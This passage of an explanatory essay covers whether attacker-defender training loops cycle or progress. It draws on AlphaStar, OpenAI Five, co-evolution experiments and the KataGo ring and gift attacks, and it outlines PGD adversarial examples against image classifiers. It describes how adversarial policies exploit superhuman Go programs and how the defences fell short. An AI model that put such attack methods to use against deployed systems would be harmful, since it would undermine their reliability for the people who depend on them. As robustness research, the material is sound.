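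Training against a large enough population can stop the cycling in some games. Suppose the strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles exist only within layers. At each step, a newcomer that beats every member of the population replaces one of them. If a layer is rock-paper-scissors and the population has only one member, newcomers can cycle through the three strategies forever. A population of three can hold the whole layer, and any strategy that beats all three must come from a higher one. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a population of fixed size reaches the top layer if it is at least as large as the widest layer. If the population already has a member above the widest layer, it only needs to be as large as the highest layer it occupies. This may be one reason it helps to start from agents that imitate good human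 play.

The proposition is hard to use in practice because measuring the layers of a large game requires searching the whole game, which would be enough to solve it. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore tested the idea on tables of results between about 1,000 sampled agents per game. In the real games, training with small populations went in circles, but in most of these games it reached the strongest agents once the population passed a critical size. In the disc game, where no agent is stronger overall than any other, training went in circles at every population size.

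### Evidence from human chess

Real games don't divide into perfect layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser grouping called Nash clusters. The top cluster contains the strategies played in the equilibrium of the whole table. Removing them and solving the remaining table gives the next cluster, and so on. If a population contains a whole cluster, any newcomer that beats every member must come from a higher cluster.

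Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for this structure in over a billion records of human games from two online chess sites. They grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as a strategy. Cluster size and the number of three-way cycles both peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, in the middle of the range, as the spinning-top picture predicts. In simulated training based on these records, populations of 50 or more reached the top, and the largest clusters had about 50 members. Each rating band averages over many styles of play, so the study may miss cycles between players of equal strength.

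Sanjaya and colleagues also found that the population size needed didn't always match the size of the largest cluster, and they give two reasons. First, covering a cluster guarantees that the next newcomer comes from a higher one, but the population may not cover any cluster after that, so later newcomers can come from lower clusters. Second, a higher cluster beats a lower one only as a whole, so individual members may still lose to strategies below them. A population large enough for the clusters may therefore be too small for the proposition about layers. The simulations in both studies also required a newcomer to beat the population only on average, which is a weaker rule than the one in the proofs.

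An agent near the top of such a game can still have a specific weakness that a generally poor strategy exploits, which would be impossible in a perfectly layered game. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that large projects have run into this problem, and mention the two systems described below.

### AlphaStar's league

In 2019 DeepMind published AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how they first trained it to imitate human players and then improved it in a league of agents. The league had three kinds of agent:

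- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, played against themselves and against saved copies of every agent in the league. They met the copies that beat them most often more frequently.
- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters played against all the saved copies, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

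The developers periodically reset the exploiters to the original imitation of human play, so each reset created a nearly new attacker. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* describes a match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a defensive wall. Oriol Vinyals, one of the developers, credited this habit to reinforcement learning in general, but especially to the exploiters.

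In smaller experiments, the team compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column below shows each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring those that win | 1,273 | 70% |
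| Half latest self, half favoured past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent that typically lost more than half its games to some earlier version of itself. Training against past versions largely prevented this forgetting but produced a much weaker agent for the same amount of training. Combining the two produced the strongest agent and the least forgetting. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

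The main agents also did increasingly well against held-out agents from outside the league, which the team had trained to follow particular human strategies. The main exploiters became less successful over time. This suggests that the main agents were becoming more robust, although it could also mean that beating them took more training than each exploiter received. Garnelo and colleagues point out that a set of test opponents measures worst-case performance well only if it contains a nearly best response to the agent being tested.

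AlphaStar then played people anonymously on the game's official server and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players. In its last 30 games with each of the three races, it won 25, 18 and 18. It lost the other 29 games to opponents who didn't know what they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues say that games played under these conditions didn't directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

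### OpenAI Five

A public trial of OpenAI Five came closer to testing repeated play. The system learned to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, without training on human games. It played about 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and 20 per cent against past versions, a mix OpenAI intended to protect against forgetting. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let anyone play it online for four days. OpenAI explained that players could exploit its earlier one-against-one bot with clever strategies, and that it didn't know how exploitable the new system was.

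Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five lost only 42 competitive games, a win rate of 99.4 per cent. According to Packt Hub, the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. It had trained only against copies of itself, so every human team was a new kind of opponent. Its high win rate is therefore strong evidence that its skill carried over to the people who played it.

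OpenAI Five's losses were spread very unevenly across teams. One team won ten games, and three others won three in a row. OpenAI Five lost about one in every 98 completed games overall, and at that rate a team would need nearly 1,000 games to win ten. The trial lasted 78 hours, enough for only about 100 games of 45 minutes each, so the team with ten wins must have been much better than average at beating OpenAI Five. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24 per cent of their games, but this figure is biased upward because it excludes every team that never won.

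The match totals don't show how the repeat winners won. Some may have been very good players. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Others may have found a weakness and used it repeatedly, since Czarnecki and colleagues refer to exploits that human players discovered in OpenAI Five. In either case, the 99 per cent win rate was a poor guide to how the system would do against its most effective opponents. Neither AlphaStar's ranked games nor this trial included an attacker trained specifically to beat the frozen agent, a test that researchers later applied to Go programs.

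## How can circling be told from progress?

Engineers usually track a training loop by its latest results, such as how often the current attacker beats the current defender. These results can look the same whether both sides are improving or going in circles. To tell the difference, engineers have to test saved checkpoints against opponents from other stages of the run, and then against opponents from outside it.

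### Win rates and ratings

Suppose an attacker trains until it beats the current defender 70 per cent of the time, and the defender then retrains until the rate falls to 50 per cent. As training continues, the attacker's success rate will alternate between 70 and 50 per cent whether both sides keep finding stronger strategies or rotate through the same three. A lasting fall in the rate is also ambiguous, because the defender may have improved or the attacker may have got worse.

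Ratings have a similar weakness. The Elo system gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one other and loses to one other, so all three get the same rating. Elo therefore predicts an even contest between rock and paper, although paper always wins. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) explains that Elo is essentially a uniform average, which ignores the cyclic part of the results.

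Elo ratings can rise even while a loop circles. Suppose engineers rate each new checkpoint only by its games against the previous one, and it wins 64 per cent of them, which adds 100 points per update. If the loop returns to its starting strategy after nine updates, the last checkpoint is rated 900 points above the first. Elo then predicts that it will win more than 99 per cent of their games, although the two are identical and it will win only half.

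### Every attacker against every defender

The main way to tell circling from progress is to test every attacker checkpoint against every defender checkpoint and put the results in a table. The two tables below are invented examples. They show the percentage of attempts in which each attacker (A1 to A5) succeeds against each defender (D1 to D5). In the first run, both sides improve steadily.

| Steady progress | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
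|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 50 | 70 | 84 | 93 | 97 |
| D2 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 84 | 93 |
| D3 | 16 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 84 |
| D4 | 7 | 16 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| D5 | 3 | 7 | 16 | 30 | 50 |

In the second run, both sides return to their original strategies every three updates.

| Three-step cycle | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| D2 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
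| D3 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| D4 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| D5 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows attackers and defenders from the same stage of training, and every entry is 50 in both tables. The entries just to the right of the diagonal show each attacker against the defender it trained to beat, and are all 70. The training loop produces only these results, so it can't be used to tell the runs apart. The tables first differ when the checkpoints are two updates apart. Attacker A1 succeeds against D3 16 per cent of the time in the first run and 70 per cent in the second.

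Each column shows how one attack fares against successive defenders. In the first table, A1's success rate falls from 50 to 3 per cent. In the second, it rises from 30 to 70 per cent between D2 and D3, so D3 has lost a defence that D2 had. Each row shows whether the attackers are getting better against one frozen defender. Two matching rows, such as D1 and D4, suggest that the defender has returned to an earlier strategy.

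The choice of checkpoints can hide a cycle. If engineers saved only every third checkpoint in the second run, every entry would be 50 and neither side would seem to change. A run that covers less than half of a long cycle can look like steady progress, as the first four copies did in the disc game.

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced this kind of comparison in 1995 for research on co-evolution, in which a computer breeds two populations of competing agents. They played each generation's champion against all the earlier champions of the opposing population, which fills in half of the table. Nolfi and Floreano later filled in the other half. According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), agents in such experiments most often cycle, repeatedly abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. The Go and GPT-Red projects described in later sections also produced such tables.

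Tables from real runs are less tidy than the invented ones. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, which competed for control of a cube. A full table for 500 generations would have needed 250,000 pairings, so they sampled every tenth champion, which reduced the number to 2,500. In one run, an early champion could beat every opponent sampled from the entire run. The algorithm replaced it because a newcomer did better against the current opponent. The opposing population then evolved a way to beat the newcomer. Anyone who deployed the latest champion would have missed a better one that the loop had already discarded.

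### Water fleas and their parasites

Biologists make the same comparison in time-shift experiments, which expose hosts to parasites from the past, present and future. In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) did this with water fleas and a bacterium that infects them. Both leave dormant forms in pond mud. They took two cores of mud from a Belgian pond and cut them into layers, each covering about two to four years. They then hatched fleas from the old eggs and exposed them to bacteria from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

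On average, bacteria infected 65 per cent of fleas from their own layer, while older bacteria infected 55 per cent of those fleas and newer bacteria infected 57 per cent. If the bacteria had been steadily improving at infecting fleas, the newer ones should have done best. Decaestecker and colleagues conclude that the bacteria adapted to whichever fleas were common at the time, then lost that advantage as the fleas changed. Bacteria from the same layer as the fleas did better than older bacteria in 10 of the 13 layers tested, and better than newer bacteria in 11.

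The infection rate among fleas and bacteria of the same age (the table's diagonal) showed no net change over the decades. But the newer bacteria produced more spores and reduced the fleas' fertility more, so they were progressing in the harm they did even though their infection rate was circling. A table of attack success rates would likewise not show whether each successful attack was doing more harm.

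Gandon, Buckling and colleagues warn in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* that only longer time shifts can distinguish an arms race from a cycle. Over short shifts, parasites from the near future do better than parasites from the recent past in both cases.

The same two opponents can behave differently in different conditions. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, grew a soil bacterium with a virus that kills it. In undisturbed soil, the bacteria were best at resisting viruses from their own time, which suggests a cycle. When the researchers kept the soil shaking in water, resistance and infectivity both rose over time. They attribute this to mixing, which exposes each bacterium to more viruses and so favours broad resistance. But such progress may not last. The review *Factors Affecting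 Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes experiments with the same pair in which an arms race later gave way to fluctuation as resistance increasingly reduced the bacteria's fitness.

### Separating the rating from the cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues split a symmetric game into a transitive part and a cyclic part, which lets us measure how much of each a run contains. The table below shows by how much each of three agents beats or loses to the others.

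| Margin for the agent in the row | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 7 | −1 | 2 |
| Y | −7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | −7 | 0 | −2 |

The averages serve as ratings, and the differences between them make up the transitive part. Based on ratings alone, X should beat Y by 2, Y should beat Z by 2, and X should beat Z by 4. Subtracting these predictions from the actual margins leaves the cyclic part, which works like rock-paper-scissors: X beats Y by 5, Y beats Z by 5, and Z beats X by 5. The cyclic part is large enough here that Z, which has the lowest rating, beats X, which has the highest.

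A quick check for a cyclic part is to add the margins round the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X. Here the sum is 7 + 7 + 1 = 15, whereas it would always be 0 if the margins were only differences between ratings. Win rates are first converted to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* shows that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if every such loop sums to zero.

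The margins of victory around a loop of three agents can sum to something other than zero even when the agents don't form a cycle. Suppose X beats Y by 7, Y beats Z by 7, and X beats Z by 1. The sum is 7 + 7 − 1 = 13, but the agents still have a consistent order, with X first, Y second and Z third. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are transitive in this looser sense, without fitting a simple difference of ratings. Researchers therefore also count cycles, meaning sets of three agents in which each beats one of the others.

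An attacker-defender table isn't symmetric, because attackers never play attackers. One solution is to treat the attacker and defender saved at the same moment as a team. A team's margin over another is its own attacker's success rate minus the other attacker's. In the three-step cycle above, team 2 beats team 1, team 3 beats team 2 and team 1 beats team 3, each by 40 points. Each team's average margin against the other two is zero, so the results are entirely cyclic. In the steady run, by contrast, team 3 beats team 1 by 68 points.

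### Opponents from outside the run

Simione and Nolfi distinguish progress against current opponents, earlier opponents and new opponents. A table of checkpoints from one run can't measure progress against new opponents. Even if the table shows steady progress, an attack that never appeared in the run could succeed 90 per cent of the time against every defender in the table.

Miconi and Channon demonstrated the problem by testing creatures from two runs against opponents from both. Some champions in one run had beaten every sampled opponent they had evolved with. No champion in the matching population of the other run had a perfect record, but its later champions did much better in the wider test, so the perfect records partly reflected weak opposition.

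A training method can also improve the results in the table without making the agents stronger. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano with simulated predators and prey. Training against all past champions, instead of only the latest, helped newer agents beat their ancestors' opponents more reliably. But in some circumstances these agents lost to agents trained without the past champions.

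*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with outside opponents. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share the memory of a simulated computer and each tries to make the others crash. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote programs and suggested changes to them, and an evolutionary search kept the most successful programs of each behavioural type.

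The researchers first bred a specialist against each of 294 programs written by people. An average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of the human programs. For 96.3 per cent of the human programs, at least one specialist could win or tie, but a player would have to know which opponent was coming to choose the right specialist.

In their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues started each run from a single human program and, in every round, bred a new program to beat the champions of earlier rounds. They did this from 96 different starting programs and tested the champions on 317 human programs. The average share of these that a champion beat or tied with rose over the rounds. One example they present beat 80.1 per cent and tied with another 4.4 per cent.

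These runs improved against outsiders although they converged only partly. The champions' behaviour changed more and more slowly, but the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, though their code remained just as varied. This tendency was weak and appeared only in statistics across many runs.

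Training against up to ten earlier champions, instead of only the latest one, reduced the number of three-way cycles by 77 per cent. But the average result against human-written programs rose over the rounds even when each program trained only against the latest champion. A loop can therefore contain many cycles and still improve against new opponents, so counting cycles cannot replace testing against opponents from outside the loop.

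The program that beat or tied 84.5 per cent of the human-written programs still lost to 49 of them, and nobody had designed those 49 to beat it.

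## What happened when a repeatedly hardened Go program met new attackers?

KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. In 2022 researchers trained an attacker that beat it almost every time, and others have since made several attempts to repair the weakness. In the longest, reported in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence and then trained new attackers against the final defender.

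### The ring attack

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The program KataGo learned the game through self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and it uses these to search possible continuations. KataGo plays better with a larger search, measured in visits per move. For recent networks, 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

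In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained their attacker in games against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped its search predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights. It started with random weights and played weaker versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

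The first attacker won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the training. The second attacker instead got KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, while the attacker surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it failed to detect the danger and lost the whole ring. This attack won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent when it used ten million.

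Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack, after the ring of stones on the board. The name is unrelated to cycling in training, so "ring attack" is less confusing.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses even to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. Wang and colleagues note that "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops", by Czarnecki and colleagues, had suggested that such nontransitive results would be rare at KataGo's level.

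Go should be a favourable setting for fixing a weakness like this. Tseng and colleagues point out that KataGo's ordinary play is already far beyond human ability, and that an attacker can only make legal moves. Because Go is adversarial, playing well does not fundamentally conflict with resisting attacks. People also understand the ring attack well enough to teach a novice how to stop it.

### Nine rounds

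The loop began with the 2022 KataGo network as the defender and the ring attacker from Wang and colleagues. In each round, Tseng and colleagues retrained the defender against the latest attacker, then retrained the attacker against the new defender. The defender played 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. They stopped its training when its win rate against the attacker levelled off. The attacker usually started against a defender with little search and faced more search as its win rate rose. They stopped its training when it won most games against a defender using a chosen number of visits, or when it had used up its compute budget.

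Finding attacks took about 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days and the nine rounds of defence took 282, where a GPU-day is one day of work by a V100, a graphics chip used for AI training. In round four, the attacker needed 1,195 GPU-days and the defender needed 8. The amount of computation required limited the later rounds, and the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly once the defender used 16 or more visits.

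With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it was training on, though it rarely reached 100 per cent. When every attacker was matched against every defender, each side generally beat all the other side's earlier versions, so the loop was making progress rather than cycling. The defenders probably remembered old attacks because their training data still included games from every earlier round.

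### New attacks on the final defender

The final defender was still vulnerable to the ninth and last attacker, which trained against a frozen version of it. The attacker won 59 per cent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits per move, and 42 per cent when the defender used 65,536. It did so with only 600 visits per move and 26 per cent of the defender's training compute.

The ninth attacker also beat every earlier defender at 4,096 visits, including the three that had held out against the attackers from rounds five, six and eight. Tseng and colleagues think those attackers had got stuck during training. Anyone who had stopped the experiment after round eight could easily have concluded, wrongly, that those three defenders were strong.

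Because the ninth attacker built on the previous eight, Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker outside the loop. It started from an early checkpoint of Wang and colleagues' attacker, which could beat the original KataGo only at a single visit and didn't yet use rings. The new attacker never played the defenders from rounds one to eight, but it still learned its own version of the ring attack, in which it leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture. At the critical moment, the defender should capture some of these stones, but instead it connects two parts of its ring and loses the whole ring. This attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute.

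At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4 per cent. Another new attacker, which started from Wang and colleagues' finished attacker, won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. Judged by these two attackers alone, the defender would have looked fairly safe at 4,096 visits, but the ninth attacker won most of its games at that setting.

### Hand-made positions and the gift attack

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried a simpler defence in the program's official training. From December 2022, about 0.1 per cent of self-play games began from positions with a ring attack under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack researchers' website, reports that the May 2023 network beat the original attacker in 94 per cent of games without search. After the researchers retrained the attacker, it moved the ring from the corner of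 the board to the middle of one side and won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Another retrained attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to the training data, and by May the attacker's win rate had fallen to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won 75 per cent of games against the May network.

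The December network also had a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In the gift attack, as Tseng and colleagues call it, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, so an attacking group that had seemed dead survives. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

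In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' online summary, Wu explains that the repetition rule almost never affects which move is best. The network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes, which suggests it never learned that the rule matters there. Wu also found that older networks misjudge the same positions, so the training against ring attacks probably didn't cause the problem. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the gift attacker won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 network.

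### A different kind of network

The ring attack also works on several other Go programs. They probably all use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. A ring can stretch across much of the board, so researchers suspected this design caused the weakness. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. But a retrained attacker won 78 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against a vision transformer, won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits.

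A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers may do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that this design cut the ring attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. But they measured this on 24 existing games from Wang and colleagues' attack, so the result doesn't show how the network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

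KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is encouraging for ordinary games, but earlier KataGo networks were also superhuman in those and still lost to ring attacks.

### What the defences gained

Tseng and colleagues define three kinds of robustness, including human robustness. A program lacks human robustness if an all-knowing observer could pick moments in a game when a person of ordinary skill, taking over from the program without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. None of the defended programs is human-robust. An amateur can stop the ring attacks almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring. People can also carry out some of the attacks. Kellin Pelrine, a Go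 expert on the research team, studied the larger ring attack and then used it without a computer's help to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an attacker that uses no more compute per move than the program and beats it a given share of the time. It can also be expressed as a fraction of the compute used to train the program. The figures in the table include the training that each attacker inherited from earlier attackers.

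| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Round nine | Ninth attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
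| Round nine | Attacker from outside the loop | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |

The defences increased the compute needed for attacks at high search levels. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won almost every game at 4,096 visits, while the ninth attacker took 7,337 and won 59 per cent. But someone who already had the eighth attacker would have needed only another 1,005 GPU-days to train the ninth. The attacker from outside the loop passed a 60 per cent win rate at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days. The nine rounds also made the defender weaker at ordinary play. It lost 66 per cent of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, though it was still superhuman.

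These figures are only upper limits on the compute an attack needs, because somebody may find a more efficient method. This happened with the December 2023 network. The attacker trained against it won 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits after 1,098 GPU-days of retraining. The larger ring attack won 35 per cent against the same network after only 293 GPU-days of retraining, all of it against the May 2024 network.

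Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly extra search improves the program's results against an attacker. Tseng and colleagues use as a baseline how quickly extra search improves a program's results against a copy of itself that stays at the old search level. All the defended programs needed more extra search than this baseline to improve by the same amount against the strongest ring attackers. Extra search was much more effective against the gift attack and the attacker from outside the loop.

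### Why did the weakness survive?

One possible reason is that nine rounds weren't enough. Each known attack was easy to defend against, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection might protect a Go program fully. But Wu describes the number of ring fights as combinatorially large. They vary in the size of the ring, the liberties of each group and whether the group inside can survive, among other things. KataGo's official training had included ring positions from several sources for more than a year, but the May 2024 network still lost to a new kind of ring.

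The attacks may also have been too similar. Every attacker in the loop started from the previous one, and all nine used rings. The rings varied in size and position, but a human would see them as much the same problem. Wu suggests that an attacker finds one or two flaws more or less by chance and then has little reason to look for others. Tseng and colleagues propose methods such as PSRO to find a wider range of strategies. These methods still depend on training good attackers, which was the most resource-intensive part of this experiment.

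A third explanation is that the network never learned the relevant concept. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggests that a convolutional network counts a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties several times. Large rings that are in danger probably occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary games, so self-play provides little training signal for a better method. In Wu's tests, breaking the ring consistently corrected the network's evaluation, even if the group inside remained surrounded.

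The vision transformer made the same kind of mistake, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, it gave White an 80 per cent chance of winning when Black was winning. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate of White's chances fell to 2 per cent, which was about right.

A commenter in the same discussion predicted that a program with this blind spot would cycle, learning to avoid rings in one corner, then losing to rings in the next and forgetting the first defence while learning the second. New rings kept working, as predicted, but the defenders in the nine-round experiment didn't forget how to beat the old ones.

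The missing concept seems the best explanation for why the ring attacks work. Rarity alone can't explain the failure, because the defender in the nine-round experiment played 18 per cent of its training games against an attacker that specialised in rings. A missing concept would also make the number and variety of attacks matter more, because a program with no general concept of rings needs to train on examples of every kind.

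## What has the contest over image classifiers established?

Changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Over about a decade they have published hundreds of papers on defending against such pictures, and many of the defences turned out not to work. Adversarial training has held up best, though mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

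### How adversarial training works

Much of the contest has taken place on CIFAR-10. Each pixel of a photograph has three colour values between 0 and 255, and in the standard version of the game the attacker may change each value by at most 8. The attack set for a picture therefore contains every picture within that limit. Mądry and colleagues train the classifier to minimise

> average over pictures x of (max over allowed versions x′ of the loss on x′)

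They hoped to bring this worst-case loss close to zero, which would guarantee that hardly any picture has an allowed version that fools the classifier.

To approximate the maximum, they attack the classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random allowed version of the picture.
2. Compute whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the classifier's loss.
3. Move every value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
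4. Bring any value that has passed the limit back to it, and repeat from step 2.

The classifier then takes one learning step on the altered pictures, and PGD starts again on the next batch.

The attackers in GANs and Go are networks that learn over many rounds, so they can fall behind the defender or get stuck. PGD instead builds each attack from scratch against the current classifier. If it always found the worst allowed version of each image and the loss were smooth, Danskin's theorem would apply, and each small training step would reduce the worst-case loss. Training would then be ordinary minimisation, which can't cycle. In practice the loss isn't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues report that the loss under attack still fell consistently during training.

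The guarantee depends on how well PGD solves the attacker's problem. Because PGD reached similar losses from many random starting points, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better. If so, a classifier that resists PGD should resist every attack in use at the time. They compared this with cryptography, which protects only against adversaries with limited computing power.

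Even a perfect solution to the training problem may leave the defender with a high loss. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best classifier for handwritten digits was right on more than 89 per cent of pictures under the strongest attacks tried, but its CIFAR-10 classifier was right on only 46 per cent.

### A defender whose weights keep flipping

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) shows that a slightly different kind of adversarial training, in which each side plays a full best response to the other's last move, can cycle forever. The defender is a linear classifier, which answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of the input's features. The attacker may shift every feature by up to ε.

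Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, and ε is 0.02. The feature is informative, but it is weak because the attacker can push its average past zero. The table follows this feature for class +1, and the signs of the shifts and averages are reversed for class −1.

| Round | Defender's current weight | Attacker's shift | Average after the shift | Defender's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
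| 1 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | +0.02 | +0.03 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |

The attacker always shifts a weak feature against its current weight. The defender then trains on data in which the feature points the other way, so it reverses the weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on a weak feature can't keep its sign in the next round. With enough weak features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

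The game nevertheless has an equilibrium. If the attacker shifts the feature by only −0.01 in class +1 and +0.01 in class −1, the feature's average is zero in both classes, so the defender's best weight for it is zero. With that weight at zero, the attacker gains nothing from any other shift. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all the weak features. Best-response training doesn't reach this classifier because the attacker uses the full shift whenever the weight isn't zero, which makes the feature informative again, with its sign reversed.

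The defender can find the equilibrium by accounting for the attacker's reply in advance. Against a linear classifier, the worst attack lowers the right answer's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With this formula in the loss, the defender has an ordinary minimisation problem to solve. For the weak feature above, each unit of weight raises the right answer's score by 0.01 on average but lets the attacker lower it by 0.02, so the best weight is again zero.

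Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 such weak features and one strong feature, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the right answer 70 per cent of the time.

| Training method | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating best responses | 100% | 0% |
| Worst attack solved by formula | 70% | 70% |

Each weak feature alone gives the right answer about 84 per cent of the time, and 2,000 of them together are almost never wrong. But the attacker can shift all of them toward the wrong answer at once. A shift of 0.02 can't reverse the strong feature, so the classifier that relies on it performs equally well with and without an attack.

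The gap also appeared when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds of five learning steps each, the alternating method had about 20 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with about 80 per cent for the formula. With one step per round, the two methods did about equally well, and each extra step made the alternating method worse.

Danskin's theorem suggests why. After a single small step, the attack is still close to the worst one for the current classifier, but further steps train the classifier against an outdated attack. The flipping weights show the danger of training too long against a fixed set of attacks, but not that standard adversarial training cycles, because Mądry and colleagues' method takes one step per attack. There is also no simple formula for the worst attack on a neural network, so engineers can't apply Balcan and colleagues'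 remedy directly.

### Defences that only blocked the search

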